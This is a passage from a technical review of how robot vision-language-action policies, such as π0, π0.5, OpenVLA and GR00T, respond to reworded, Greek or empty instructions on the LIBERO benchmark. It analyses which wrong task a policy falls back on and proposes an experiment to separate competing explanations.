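| Random in each episode | A mix of successes and errors | Similar success rates | Similar losses for any unfamiliar word |
| Random in training | Same error each time | Different phrases fail | Hard to predict |

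### One-word changes

*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) compares phrasings that differ by one small edit, running π0.5 on LIBERO from 50 starting layouts per phrase. π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". If the policy were guessing afresh in each episode, the rates should fall between these extremes, so its response to each phrase must be fairly stable.

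Policies also failed on some words in more than one setting, as the systematic version of this view predicts. The score was 0% when "hot plate" named a destination instead of the thing to switch on. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's score by 56 points and π0's score on SimplerEnv by 19 points.

Other wording changes followed no such rule. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points, which is hard to call a misunderstanding in the ordinary sense because the two words mean the same thing. Capitalization can change how a model splits a word into pieces, and the policy may be sensitive to those pieces.

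The π0 in these tests had already trained on rephrased instructions, so such training doesn't always remove the problem.

Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, also found that the choice of words matters more than the presence of unfamiliar text. Random irrelevant text lowered performance by up to 10%, while text of the same length that resembled robot commands lowered it by around 50%. Paraphrases written by people lowered it by nearly 20%. A policy that picks up command-like words without identifying which ones belong to the request would behave this way, but so would a lookup whose key includes the extra words.

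### Rules for rewriting instructions

If misreadings are systematic, it should be possible to list the troublesome words and avoid them. Watts and Cui tried this without changing the policy. They scored many phrasings of eight simulated tasks, plus phrasings of tasks for which they had only recorded demonstrations. A language model then condensed the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". Before each episode, another model rewrote the user's instruction to follow these rules.

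On 12 tasks that had not been used to develop the rules, Watts and Cui raised π0's success rate by 16 to 27% relative to the unmodified instructions. π0 succeeded only 23 to 26% of the time with those instructions, so the gain is roughly 4 to 6 percentage points. Part of the gain came from rewriting the instructions at all, whatever the rules. On everyday phrasings written by a model, the rules beat a rewriter with a single generic rule by only 5 to 7%.

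Still, rules learned on some tasks did help on others, which would not happen if the misreadings were purely random. In the replication with π0.5, success on trained tasks rose from 93.6% to 97.8%, and the largest gains came from replacing specific nouns. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" gained 45 points on the few test phrases that used those words, and changing "dish" to "plate" gained 24.

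But the regularity has limits. When Watts and Cui asked for rules that held on every task, the rules they got changed little and brought no gain, so they had to ask for rules that help on average instead.

### What success after rewording shows

Watts and Cui also searched for the best phrasing of each task. In each of three rounds, a model proposed 16 phrasings, guided by the scores of all earlier ones. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on seven tasks that used nouns absent from its robot training than on five tasks that used only familiar nouns. With the best phrasing for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. The gain was just as large on starting layouts not used in the search.

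The policy's weights and the scenes stayed the same, so π0 must already have had the movements for many of the tasks it was failing. But this doesn't show that π0 had misunderstood the original sentence. A lookup policy would also succeed once the wording was closer to the right key, and a policy that relies on the scene would succeed once the wording gave it stronger evidence. A search also keeps any phrase that works, even if it works only because a capital letter is missing.

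One result fits a lookup of memorised phrases better than a misreading. In Watts and Cui's search for one-word effects on π0.5, 44% of the phrase pairs they tried on trained tasks gave a significant difference, compared with 5% on untrained tasks, which is about what chance alone would produce at their significance threshold. A policy that misunderstands "dish" should misunderstand it on any task, whereas a lookup can fail only on tasks that have a memorised phrase. But π0.5 completes only about half of the untrained tasks, and its actions may depend less on the instruction there, in which case a misread word would have less effect.

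In another stove task, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove". The second phrase is a LIBERO-Goal training instruction, and π0.5 rarely fails in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, so this result probably comes from a different kitchen. If unfamiliar words were the problem, the trained phrase should have worked better. The trained phrase may have triggered movements for a stove in another position, while "fire up" did not. Watts and Cui leave the cause of these differences open.

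### How much of the error is noise

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* separates steady error from noise within a single policy. It treats the action that a policy predicts from phrasing k as the sum of three parts:

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = a* + bₖ + εₖ

Here a* is a correct action, bₖ is the steady error that comes with phrasing k, and εₖ is random error that averages zero. If the policy predicts K actions from the same phrasing and the random errors are independent with variance σ², the expected squared error of their mean is

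‖bₖ‖² + σ²/K

More samples reduce the second term but not the first. So if unfamiliar wording mainly makes the reading noisy, averaging should recover most of the loss.

The researchers tested this with the original OpenVLA, the model that OpenVLA-OFT builds on, in 250 LIBERO-Spatial episodes per condition. They executed the prediction closest to the others instead of averaging the predictions, to avoid blending incompatible movements.

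| Instruction | How the policy chose its action | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained wording | Most probable action | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | Most probable action | 47.6% |
| One paraphrase | Most central of four samples | 58.0% |
| Three paraphrases | Most central of their three actions | 53.2% |

Sampling recovered 10.4 of the 38 points lost, leaving the policy 27.6 points below its success with the trained wording. Four samples can't remove all the noise, but most of the loss looks like consistent error.

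The last row doesn't fit well with the idea that each paraphrase contains its own misread word. Errors in different directions should partly cancel when the policy compares three paraphrases, but the gain over a single paraphrase was only 5.6 points and could be chance. The paraphrases apparently share much of their error. A common fallback would produce that pattern, and so would a general failure to recognise anything except the training sentence. The study doesn't identify the direction of the shared error, so its results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

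### Which Greek sentences failed

Kirouane and colleagues trained their bilingual policy three times, changing only the random seed, to test whether training introduces randomness. English success varied by one point between runs, while Greek success ranged from 48.6% to 80.2%. The table gives Greek success for each LIBERO-Goal task, and each figure is based on 50 episodes.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
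| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowl on the plate | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Bowl on top of the cabinet | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Turn on the stove | 90% | 98% | 78% |
| Plate to the front of the stove | 72% | 96% | 96% |
| Top drawer open, bowl inside | 24% | 86% | 92% |
| Bowl on the stove | 24% | 60% | 58% |
| Wine bottle on the rack | 74% | 68% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 2% | 94% | 36% |
| Wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 0% | 94% | 0% |
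| Open the middle drawer | 8% | 8% | 0% |

Most of the failures depended on the random seed. The clearest case is the task of putting the wine bottle on top of the cabinet, which one run nearly always completed and the other two never did. The instruction and the demonstrations were the same in all three runs, so neither a bad translation nor a word that is inherently hard for the text network can be the whole explanation.

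The paper states in one place that no task failed in all three runs, but its results show that opening the middle drawer did. The wording doesn't easily explain this failure either. The Greek sentence is literal and unambiguous, and a second translator produced the same one. By contrast, the training translation of "stove" also means "kitchen", yet the robot usually managed two of the three tasks that involve it.

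This is good evidence for randomness in training, but not for randomness in each episode. A policy that picked a new reading at random every time would not score 0 out of 50 on one sentence and 94% on a very similar one. Each training run seems to have produced its own reading, which stayed the same across episodes.

The results also don't fit the simple explanation that the policy misreads one word. In run 1, the policy usually put the wine bottle on the rack when told to, so it could act on the Greek for "wine bottle" in one sentence but not in another. In run 3, it failed both wine bottle tasks every time, which could mean that it never learned the phrase.

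When Kirouane and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 90 short tasks of LIBERO-100, the spread between runs shrank from 31.6 points to 2.4. Averaging over more tasks should account for some of the drop, since nine times as many tasks would cut the spread to about 10 points if tasks varied independently. The rest may reflect how little the policy followed the Greek instructions there. It scored only about 7 points higher with the correct sentence than with a wrong one.

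Part of the difficulty may come from how the text network splits Greek. It breaks the ten Greek instructions into 274 pieces, many of them single letters, compared with 72 for the English ones. As a result, the sentences for the bowl and the wine bottle on top of the cabinet share most of their pieces. But a smaller text network that splits Greek into fewer pieces learned Greek less well, so the splitting can't be the only cause.

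### Training on more phrasings

If a policy's interpretation of a phrase depends on chance because the training data don't determine it, more varied data should reduce the role of chance. Kirouane and colleagues tested this by training three more policies with seven Greek phrasings of each task instead of one, keeping the share of Greek the same. They then tested both these policies and the ones trained with one Greek phrasing on a new Greek translation by a different language model. For comparison, they also reworded the English commands for the policies trained with one Greek phrasing, first changing only the syntax and then replacing nouns as well.

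| Test | Points lost in each of three runs | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Greek wording, one phrasing in training | 30.8, 24.8, 14.4 | 23.3 |
| New Greek wording, seven phrasings in training | 12.4, 11.2, 13.4 | 12.3 |
| New English syntax | 2.8, 6.6, 2.4 | 3.9 |
| New English nouns in seven of ten commands | 2.6, 2.2, 9.4 | 4.7 |

Using seven phrasings instead of one roughly halved the loss and cut the range between runs from 16.4 points to 2.2. This fits the idea that a single phrasing does not fully determine how the policy reads an instruction. With only three runs in each group, though, a separation this clean would arise by chance one time in ten.

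The policies were also trained on only one English phrasing per task, yet they performed well with new ones, so a single phrasing in the robot data is not enough to make a policy brittle. The text network probably represented English far better before any robot training, so that "hob" and "stove" were already close. This is some of the best support for the misreading view, because it ties the drop in performance to how well the model represents the language. It doesn't rule out a lookup that measures distance by meaning, which would also work better in English.

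The drop in task completion also did not depend in any obvious way on how far the new wording was from the old. One policy trained on seven phrasings completed 42.6% of tasks with a mildly reworded Greek set, but 78.6% with a set whose structure differed much more.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (*In-Context VLA*, 2026) built a system that adds short descriptions to the prompt, such as where the mug is relative to the gripper. They trained it with 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 wordings of each description and tested it on paraphrased instructions. The benefit of more wordings levelled off at about 24. When they paraphrased the instruction, success fell from 95.8% to 77.2% with a single training wording, but only from 97.4% to 94.6% with varied wordings.

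However, the 24 wordings were versions of the added descriptions, not of the instruction. At test time the descriptions also give the policy the target's location, which makes the instruction less important. So 24 is at best a rough guide to how many phrasings of a command a robot needs, though it is close to the 21 per task that removed the loss for the original OpenVLA in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*.

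### Which failures look like misreadings

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on the 90 short LIBERO-100 tasks, which neither policy had trained on, to find out how policies fail. One annotator sorted every instruction that led to at least one failure into one of four groups.

| Failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
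| Task misunderstanding | Takes the wrong one of several identical bowls | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution error | Reaches the right object but misjudges the movement | 23% | 22% |
| Planning failure | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

The misunderstandings are the closest thing in this literature to misreading, because the robot's action matches another recognisable meaning of the instruction. When asked for "the middle bowl", the policy took the bowl in the middle of the camera image, but the instruction meant the one in the middle of the row on the table. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the policies interpret such phrases relative to the image.

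The line between misunderstandings and perception failures is partly a matter of definition. Picking the wrong object counts as a misunderstanding if the instruction identifies the requested object by position, and as a perception failure if the instruction names it. But a robot that picks up a can when asked for the milk may have seen both objects clearly and misread "milk". If every perception failure were a misreading, the share of misreadings would rise to 72% for both policies.

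The share could also be lower than 47 to 50%. When Fang and colleagues' robot took the middle cup, its usual target, instead of the left or right one, it could have misread the position or followed a habit, and it is hard to tell which from a video. The percentages also count instructions, not episodes, and the tasks were new to the policies, so they are weak evidence of how often policies misread a reworded version of a trained task.

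### Whether reliance on language makes rewording more harmful

A policy can only lose success by misreading if its success depends on reading. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* measures that dependence with a wrong-instruction control, still scoring the original task:

language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

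| Policy | Suite | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction | Language share | Change with a paraphrase, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8% | 74.4% | 23% | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | 2% | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100% | −10.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0% | 87.0% | 8% | −3.0 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8% | 72.4% | 27% | −1.2 |
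| π0.5 | Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | 67% | +1.0 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2% | 0.0% | 100% | −7.2 |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0% | 58.0% | 39% | −4.0 |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6% | 2.4% | 97% | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 87.6% | 1.2% | 99% | −15.6 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0% | 0.0% | 100% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 55.0% | 0.0% | 100% | −19.0 |

Large losses occur only where the language share is close to 100%. To some extent this has to be true. If a paraphrase does no more harm than a completely wrong instruction, it can't lower OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO-Object by more than 1.6 points.

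However, a policy can depend heavily on the instruction and still lose little when it is paraphrased. π0.5 depends on the instruction for two thirds of its success on LIBERO-Object and loses nothing to a paraphrase. On LIBERO-Goal all three policies depend on the instruction completely, but OpenVLA loses 48% of its success, OpenVLA-OFT 10% and π0.5 7%. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same demonstrations, so the difference between them can't come from how well that network originally handled English. OpenVLA-OFT predicts actions differently and has an extra camera and readings of the arm's position, any of which might contribute to the difference.

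The size of the drop also depends on the kind of rewording. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA lost 14.8 points when synonyms replaced words but the structure stayed the same, 28.8 with typing errors and odd capitals, and 48.0 when the sentence had a new structure. Kim and colleagues found that renaming objects caused most of the loss, but these paraphrases were meant to keep every reference to an object intact, so misread nouns can't be the main reason for the 48-point drop.

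Some apparent misreadings may be correct readings of bad paraphrases. One of the researchers checked 240 of the paraphrases without seeing their type and judged that 78 asked for a different task. Excluding those 78 barely changed the losses. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA still lost 31.8 points on the paraphrases that kept the meaning, compared with 55.8 on those that changed it. This suggests meaning had some effect on that suite, but across all the suites the researcher's judgement didn't predict how many points a policy lost. Similarity to the training sentence predicted the loss for OpenVLA, but only weakly for OpenVLA-OFT and not at all for π0.5.

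A simple lookup would have done much better than OpenVLA, even though the evidence above might suggest that OpenVLA uses one. Matching each LIBERO-Goal paraphrase to the training instruction with the most similar three-letter sequences finds the right task 98.6% of the time. With the matched instructions, OpenVLA should have succeeded in about 75% of episodes. With the paraphrases themselves, it succeeded in 39.2%.

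## Whether the substitute task is random, the most frequent or the closest in wording

A policy could choose the wrong trained task in at least three ways. It might pick one at random, pick the one it practised most, or pick the one whose trained instruction is most similar to the new wording. These explanations predict different behaviour when the command or the training data change.

| Account | Same command, repeated | Different command | Different training shares |
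| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Substitutes vary | Substitutes vary | No effect |
| Most frequent | Same substitute | Same substitute | Substitute follows the commonest task |
| Closest in wording | Same substitute | Substitute changes with the command | Little effect |

A real policy could combine these, for instance by following the closest wording when one stands out and doing a well-practised task otherwise.

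### How unlikely 29 out of 42 is

The best data on which task a policy substitutes come from Kirouane and colleagues. Under Greek instructions, their robot substituted a wrong task 42 times, and in 29 of those cases it put the bowl on top of the cabinet. An even spread over the nine wrong tasks would give about 4.7 substitutions per task. If every substitution were an independent random pick from the nine, the chance that any one task was picked 29 or more times would be less than one in a million billion.

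But the 42 episodes aren't independent. The test's hundred episodes used ten commands, about ten episodes each, and a trained policy tends to respond to the same sentence the same way each time. Three commands that always led to the bowl and the cabinet could produce 29 substitutions almost by themselves.

The paper reports that the command to put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet accounts for eight of the 29 episodes. Two other commands could supply at most 20 of the remaining 21, so at least four commands must have contributed, though one may have contributed only a single episode.

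A fairer test treats each command as one random choice, fixed during training. This policy mostly failed on five of the ten Greek commands. If each of the five had settled on one of its nine wrong tasks at random, at least three would share the same task about 8% of the time, and at least four about 0.4% of the time. The result rules out a policy that guesses anew in each episode, but it is only moderate evidence against one that acquired its errors by accident during training.

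### Demonstrations per sentence

"Most frequent" can refer to at least four counts: demonstrations of each instruction, time steps spent on each task, tasks that involve a given object, and similar tasks across everything the policy trained on. Which task is most frequent depends on the count used.

LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations per task, but many policies learn from fewer. *VLA-OS* (2025) describes the usual cleaning, which removes moments when the robot does nothing and discards demonstrations that fail when replayed in the simulator. The number kept depends on the software. The dataset that *ELMO* (2026) uses has 1,693 of the 2,000 original demonstrations in the four suites, while the procedure in *La-JEPA* (2026) keeps 1,777.

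The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks are therefore equally common in the original release but not necessarily in the data that a policy sees. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, list the counts for five of them:

| LIBERO-Goal task | Demonstrations |
| --- | --- |
| Bowl on top of the cabinet | 47 |
| Wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 45 |
| Plate to the front of the stove | 39 |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 39 |
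| Wine bottle on the rack | 38 |

The demonstration counts per task are probably below 50 because the dataset was filtered. Putting the bowl on top of the cabinet has the most demonstrations. It is also the task that Kirouane and colleagues' robot favoured and the default of NVIDIA's GR00T checkpoint, which was trained on a filtered version of LIBERO-Goal.

But the lead in demonstrations is much too small to explain how often policies performed this task. Even if filtering had cut all nine other tasks to 38 demonstrations, the bowl and cabinet task would make up only 12% of the data, yet it made up 69% of the Greek substitutions and 52% of the tasks that NVIDIA's checkpoint completed with an empty instruction. If the policy were exaggerating small differences in its data, the wine bottle on the cabinet, with 45 demonstrations, should be a close second.

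Jang and colleagues provide a cleaner test with the GR00T model they fine-tuned themselves, using exactly 20 demonstrations of each task. When the instruction was empty, two tasks, putting the wine bottle on the rack and turning on the stove, still made up 97 of the model's 126 completions. They would have made up about 25 if completions had been spread evenly across the tasks.

That model had earlier been trained on LIBERO-Long, which might have left it with a preference for certain tasks. One LIBERO-Long instruction asks the robot to turn on a stove, but none involves a wine bottle, according to the goal predicates that Trinh and colleagues list. The earlier training therefore doesn't readily explain which task the model performs most often.

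### Time steps and objects

The training loss adds up errors over every time step, so a long demonstration counts for more than a short one. If task k has nₖ demonstrations with an average length of Tₖ steps, its share of the training examples is

nₖTₖ / Σⱼ nⱼTⱼ

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that policies are biased towards relying on vision alone because each demonstration supplies many pairs of images and actions but only one instruction.

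Counted by time steps, the most common LIBERO-Goal task is probably opening the top drawer and putting the bowl inside, since it has two parts. None of Jang and colleagues' six checkpoints defaulted to it. Time steps also probably matter little for the choice of task, because the robot largely commits to a task in its first few movements, and every demonstration has about the same number of first movements regardless of its length.

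Object frequency better explains the choice of substitute task. Five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks involve the bowl. The arm first picks up the bowl in three tasks and the wine bottle in two, and no other object is the first to be picked up or turned in more than one. A policy that had learned only how episodes usually begin would therefore reach for the bowl more often than for any other object.

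Given an empty instruction, two of Jang and colleagues' checkpoints touched the bowl first far more often than three tasks in ten would suggest. Fast-WAM did so in 186 of 200 episodes and Evo-1 in 151. Their fine-tuned GR00T touched the wine bottle first in 91 episodes and the stove first in 74. The number of tasks that use an object may bias some policies towards it, but it doesn't determine what they do. It also can't explain where a robot puts the bowl after picking it up.

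### Tasks across all the training suites

A policy trained on all four LIBERO suites has seen the bowl go onto the plate many more times than LIBERO-Goal alone would suggest, because every LIBERO-Spatial task has that goal. Of the 40 tasks in the four suites, 11 involve putting a bowl on a plate, just over a quarter.

This could explain why three checkpoints default to that task. The explanation is an inference from Trinh and colleagues' list of goals and the training data in Jang and colleagues' appendix. Jang and colleagues conclude only that the default depends on the checkpoint and its training.

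| Checkpoint | LIBERO training data, as documented | Default task | Share of completions with an empty instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | All four suites | Bowl on the plate | 119 of 188 |
| Evo-1 | All four suites | Bowl on the plate | 70 of 113 |
| Fast-WAM | All four suites in the original code, not stated for this checkpoint | Bowl on the plate | 53 of 61 |
| SmolVLA | Not documented | Turn on the stove | 5 of 5 |
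| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | LIBERO-Goal | Bowl on top of the cabinet | 45 of 87 |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | LIBERO-Long, then LIBERO-Goal | Wine bottle on the rack | 52 of 126 |

In their main text, Jang and colleagues treat four of these policies as trained on all four suites, as far as the documentation shows. Of those four, all but SmolVLA default to putting the bowl on the plate. The appendix gives firm evidence of training on all four suites only for π0.5 and Evo-1.

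The pattern is suggestive, but both checkpoints known to lack LIBERO-Spatial are GR00T models, so the difference could come from the architecture. Comparing one architecture with and without the extra suites would be more convincing. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT both ways, and the version trained on LIBERO-Goal alone defaulted to turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. If the version trained on all four suites defaults to the plate, that would be much stronger evidence that the training data explains the difference.

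Trinh and colleagues' experiment offers a little more support. They replaced the object names in LIBERO-Goal instructions with other names, and their policy still completed the original task in 11.5% of episodes on average. The rate was highest, at 48.3%, for putting the bowl on the plate, as would be expected if the policy defaulted to that task. However, each of the ten tasks had only three altered instructions, one for each random seed. The replacement names also included "black bowl", which leaves the meaning of "bowl" intact, so one lucky draw could account for much of the difference.

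### Reshuffling the wrong commands

If a policy has a single fallback, the fallback shouldn't depend on which unclear sentence the policy receives. Kirouane and colleagues tested this with a wrong-instruction control. They gave the policy a Greek sentence for a task other than the starting state's own, and recorded how often it completed the starting state's task anyway.

With the first assignment of wrong sentences, the policy succeeded on only one of the ten tasks. It put the bowl on top of the cabinet in 44% of the episodes that started from that task's states. The researchers then reshuffled the sentences so that every starting state got a different wrong one. The success rate on that task fell to zero, and the policy began to succeed in some episodes of five other tasks.

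A policy that always put the bowl on the cabinet when the Greek was unclear would have scored about the same both times. Kirouane and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of the policy they tested depends on the content of the sentence, even when the sentence is wrong. But they also describe the failures as "one over-practised behaviour", because so many end with the bowl on the cabinet.

These descriptions are partly compatible. The policy follows some Greek sentences well, such as the one for turning on the stove, so it needs no fallback for them. If the reshuffling paired the bowl and cabinet states with such a sentence, their score would drop to zero even if the policy had a single fallback for every sentence it couldn't follow.

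But a single fallback can't explain why the five other tasks were also completed by mistake, because a policy that either obeyed the sentence or put the bowl on the cabinet would never do that. Some sentences must lead to other wrong tasks, which is consistent with the 13 Greek substitutions that didn't involve the cabinet top. At most, the data support the conclusion that several sentences lead to the same wrong task and a few lead to others.

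The control also adds less evidence for a favourite task than it seems to, because it is closer to a repeat of the first test than to a second piece of evidence. In the control, 38 episodes in which the robot put the bowl on the cabinet were counted as substitutions, compared with 29 under the correct Greek sentences. If both tests used the same ten sentences, paired with different starting states, the robot should do much the same things in both. In about nine of the 38 episodes, the robot was probably following a sentence that told it to put the bowl on the cabinet. Counting every completion of that task, correct or not, gives roughly 38 in a hundred episodes with the correct sentences and 42 in the control.

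Calling the task "over-practised" is also a guess about the cause. The policy performs it well on command, but it performs the bowl-on-the-plate task at least as well.

### Whether closeness in wording predicts the favourite

Kirouane and colleagues checked one simple form of closeness, whether the wrong sentence shares a noun with the task that the robot completed. Sharing a noun made no difference. After the reshuffling, the robot sometimes succeeded at three of the six tasks whose wrong sentence shared a noun with them, and at two of the four whose wrong sentence did not.

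The paper prints the Greek sentences, so word overlap can also be checked. The table below lists the five commands that the policy mostly failed to follow, with overlap measured as in the earlier merlot example.

| Greek command | Success | Closest other Greek instruction | Overlap with it | Overlap with "bowl on top of the cabinet" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 0% | Bowl on top of the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.63 |
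| Cream cheese in the bowl | 2% | Bowl on the plate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Open the middle drawer | 8% | Top drawer open, bowl inside | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Bowl on the stove | 24% | Bowl on the plate, narrowly | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Top drawer open, bowl inside | 24% | Bowl on the plate or on the stove | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The wine bottle command is the only one whose wording is closest to the favourite task. It accounts for eight of the 29 substitutions, and the other 21 came from commands worded more like some other instruction. Word overlap therefore explains the most striking single error but not the overall pattern. The policy's text network may place sentences closer together or further apart than their word overlap would suggest, especially since it breaks Greek into many small pieces, but nobody has measured those distances for this policy.

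Closeness predicts the substitute task better when instructions are in English. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, word overlap identified about half of π0.5's substitutes, and similarity between the model's internal states identified about three quarters, though most of those tests changed what the instruction asked for.

Jang and colleagues provide further evidence that the wording of an instruction affects what the policy does. They gave their fine-tuned GR00T, and the three versions trained to wait, six instructions that name absent objects, such as "open the refrigerator door". Each instruction led to the same pattern of outcomes in all four models. A policy that always defaulted to one behavior would respond to all six instructions in the same way, and random effects of fine-tuning would make the models differ. However, all four models started from the same checkpoint, so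 a random effect of earlier training could explain the shared patterns.

### A policy that never learned Greek

Kirouane and colleagues' English-only policy shows more clearly what a policy does when it can get almost no information from the instruction. With Greek instructions, it succeeded in 34% of the episodes where the task was to put the bowl on the plate and 32% of those where the task was to put it on the stove. It averaged 9.0% over all ten tasks, so the other eight must have averaged about 3%.

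These figures are what one would expect if the Greek had no effect. Suppose the policy does task k with probability qₖ, whatever the sentence. Its success rate on the sentence for task k is then also qₖ, and the ten success rates must add up to no more than 1:

Σₖ P(does task k | sentence k) = Σₖ qₖ ≤ 1

The English-only policy's success rates add up to 0.90, so it could have been ignoring the sentences and completing some task in 90% of episodes, usually one of those two. The bilingual policy's rates add up to 4.86, which is only possible if the sentences affect what it does.

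Both policies learned from the same LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, and both seem to default to tasks involving the bowl. But the English-only policy tended to put the bowl on the plate or the stove and almost never on top of the cabinet, where the bilingual policy put it most often. How often each task appeared in the demonstrations can't explain that difference. The English-only policy also tended to use the plate without any fine-tuning on LIBERO-Spatial, which weakens the case that this suite caused the bowl-on-plate default.

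### Making one task more common

In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of frequency directly, on a small scale, by varying it. They placed one object on each side of a container and trained policies to move either object into it. One task had 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as many demonstrations as the other.

They then gave the instruction for the rarer task and looked at the probabilities that the policy assigned to sideways movements. If P_H is the total probability of moving towards the common task's object and P_T that of moving towards the rare one's, their score is

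P_H / (P_H + P_T)

A score of 0.5 means no preference. As the imbalance grew, the score rose and the arm more often moved first towards the common task's object. Swapping which object was common reversed the preference, so the arm wasn't simply biased to one side. Hiding the parts of the image most relevant to the rare task pushed the policy further towards the common one.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that frequency can influence which way a robot goes. It doesn't show whether this happens when the wording is unfamiliar, because the instructions used trained wording. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept the common task's data fixed and removed demonstrations of the rare one, so at a ratio of 20 to 1 the policy had both a strong bias toward the common task and very little training on the commanded one.

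Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the lack of practice matters a great deal. They trained a policy on ten LIBERO tasks with 5 to 46 demonstrations each, then tried sampling the rare tasks more often during training, which repeats the same few demonstrations without adding variety. Average success was 26.5% without the extra sampling and between 25.1% and 27.1% with it. If the problem were only that the policy trained on the common tasks more often, the extra sampling should have helped.

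In the rarer tasks, the arm often failed to reach the right object. When the task with the bowl on top of the cabinet had 8 demonstrations instead of 47, the arm failed to reach the bowl in 93% of episodes, up from 10%. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to poorer spatial reasoning, while Chen and colleagues, who used the same training set, attribute failures on rare tasks to a bias towards common ones. The arm would be counted as failing to reach the bowl whether it misjudged the distance or headed for another object.

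That training set could also be used to test the inference about LIBERO-Spatial. Its three most common tasks all involve putting a bowl on a plate and make up 93 of the 154 demonstrations, while its five LIBERO-Goal tasks have 5 to 9 demonstrations each. If the policy often puts the bowl on the plate when it fails one of those five tasks, that would show that habits from one suite carry over to another.

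### An experiment that would separate the accounts

No study covered here varies both the frequency of tasks and the distance of the wording while recording which task the robot completes. The LIBERO-Goal kitchen would suit this experiment. Jang and colleagues' GR00T reached 92.5% with 20 demonstrations per task, so researchers could train some policies on 20 demonstrations of each task and others on the same data plus 30 more demonstrations of pushing the plate. Both groups would then have the same data for the commanded tasks, which avoids the problem in Chen and colleagues' design. A stronger imbalance would need new demonstrations, because LIBERO has only 50 per task.

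Both groups would then receive new wordings of one trained task, each resembling a different wrong instruction. If the task is to put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet, "set the merlot on top of the cabinet" overlaps most with the instruction to put the bowl on the cabinet, and "stand the wine bottle on the cupboard" with the instruction to put the wine bottle on the rack.

| Training data | New wording | If random | If most frequent | If closest in wording |
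| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | "merlot" | No favourite | No favourite | Bowl on the cabinet |
| Equal | "cupboard" | No favourite | No favourite | Wine bottle on the rack |
| Extra plate demonstrations | "merlot" | No favourite | Plate pushed | Bowl on the cabinet |
| Extra plate demonstrations | "cupboard" | No favourite | Plate pushed | Wine bottle on the rack |

Researchers would have to check every goal predicate and record the first object the gripper touches, so that an abandoned attempt still counts as evidence. They would also run each policy with an empty instruction, to find its default before any rewording, and with trained instructions for other tasks, to confirm that it responds to language at all.

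The answer may well be a mixture, and one equation can estimate its parts. For a wrong task j and a new wording ℓ,

log P(j | ℓ) = α log nⱼ − β d(ℓ, ℓⱼ) + cⱼ + constant

Here nⱼ is the number of demonstrations of task j, d is the distance from the new wording to task j's trained instruction, and cⱼ covers any other reason the policy favours the task, such as an object that is easy to reach. A large α would support the frequency explanation, and a large β would support the closeness explanation. If α, β and every cⱼ were zero, the choice would be random. If cⱼ changed whenever researchers retrained the policy with a new seed, the policy's favourite task would be due to chance in training.

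Estimating that last part takes several training runs per group. With four runs in each of two groups, the groups would separate perfectly by chance about 3% of the time, compared with 10% with three runs per group, the number Kirouane and colleagues used. Each run should also be tested on many different rewordings, since ten more episodes with the same sentence may add little to the first few.

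## Whether the fallback shows a wrong goal or a failure to understand

Even if researchers could predict every substitute task, they could still disagree about what kind of failure each one shows. Kirouane and colleagues trained a bilingual robot. When asked in Greek to put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet, it put the bowl there in eight of about ten episodes. In English, the same policy placed the bottle correctly 98% of the time, so it could perform the movements. Kirouane and colleagues call this a failure of comprehension. One could also say that the robot competently pursued the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

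The same question would arise if an English speaker asked for "the merlot" and got the bowl. The answer depends on whether reading the sentence is one of the skills the task requires.

### Applying the two definitions

To count a failure as a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues require a low reward and behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like a fixed rule. A robot policy trained by behaviour cloning has no reward, but the goal predicate for the bottle can stand in for one. It stays false, which meets the first condition. The second depends on whether the robot's path looks goal-directed.

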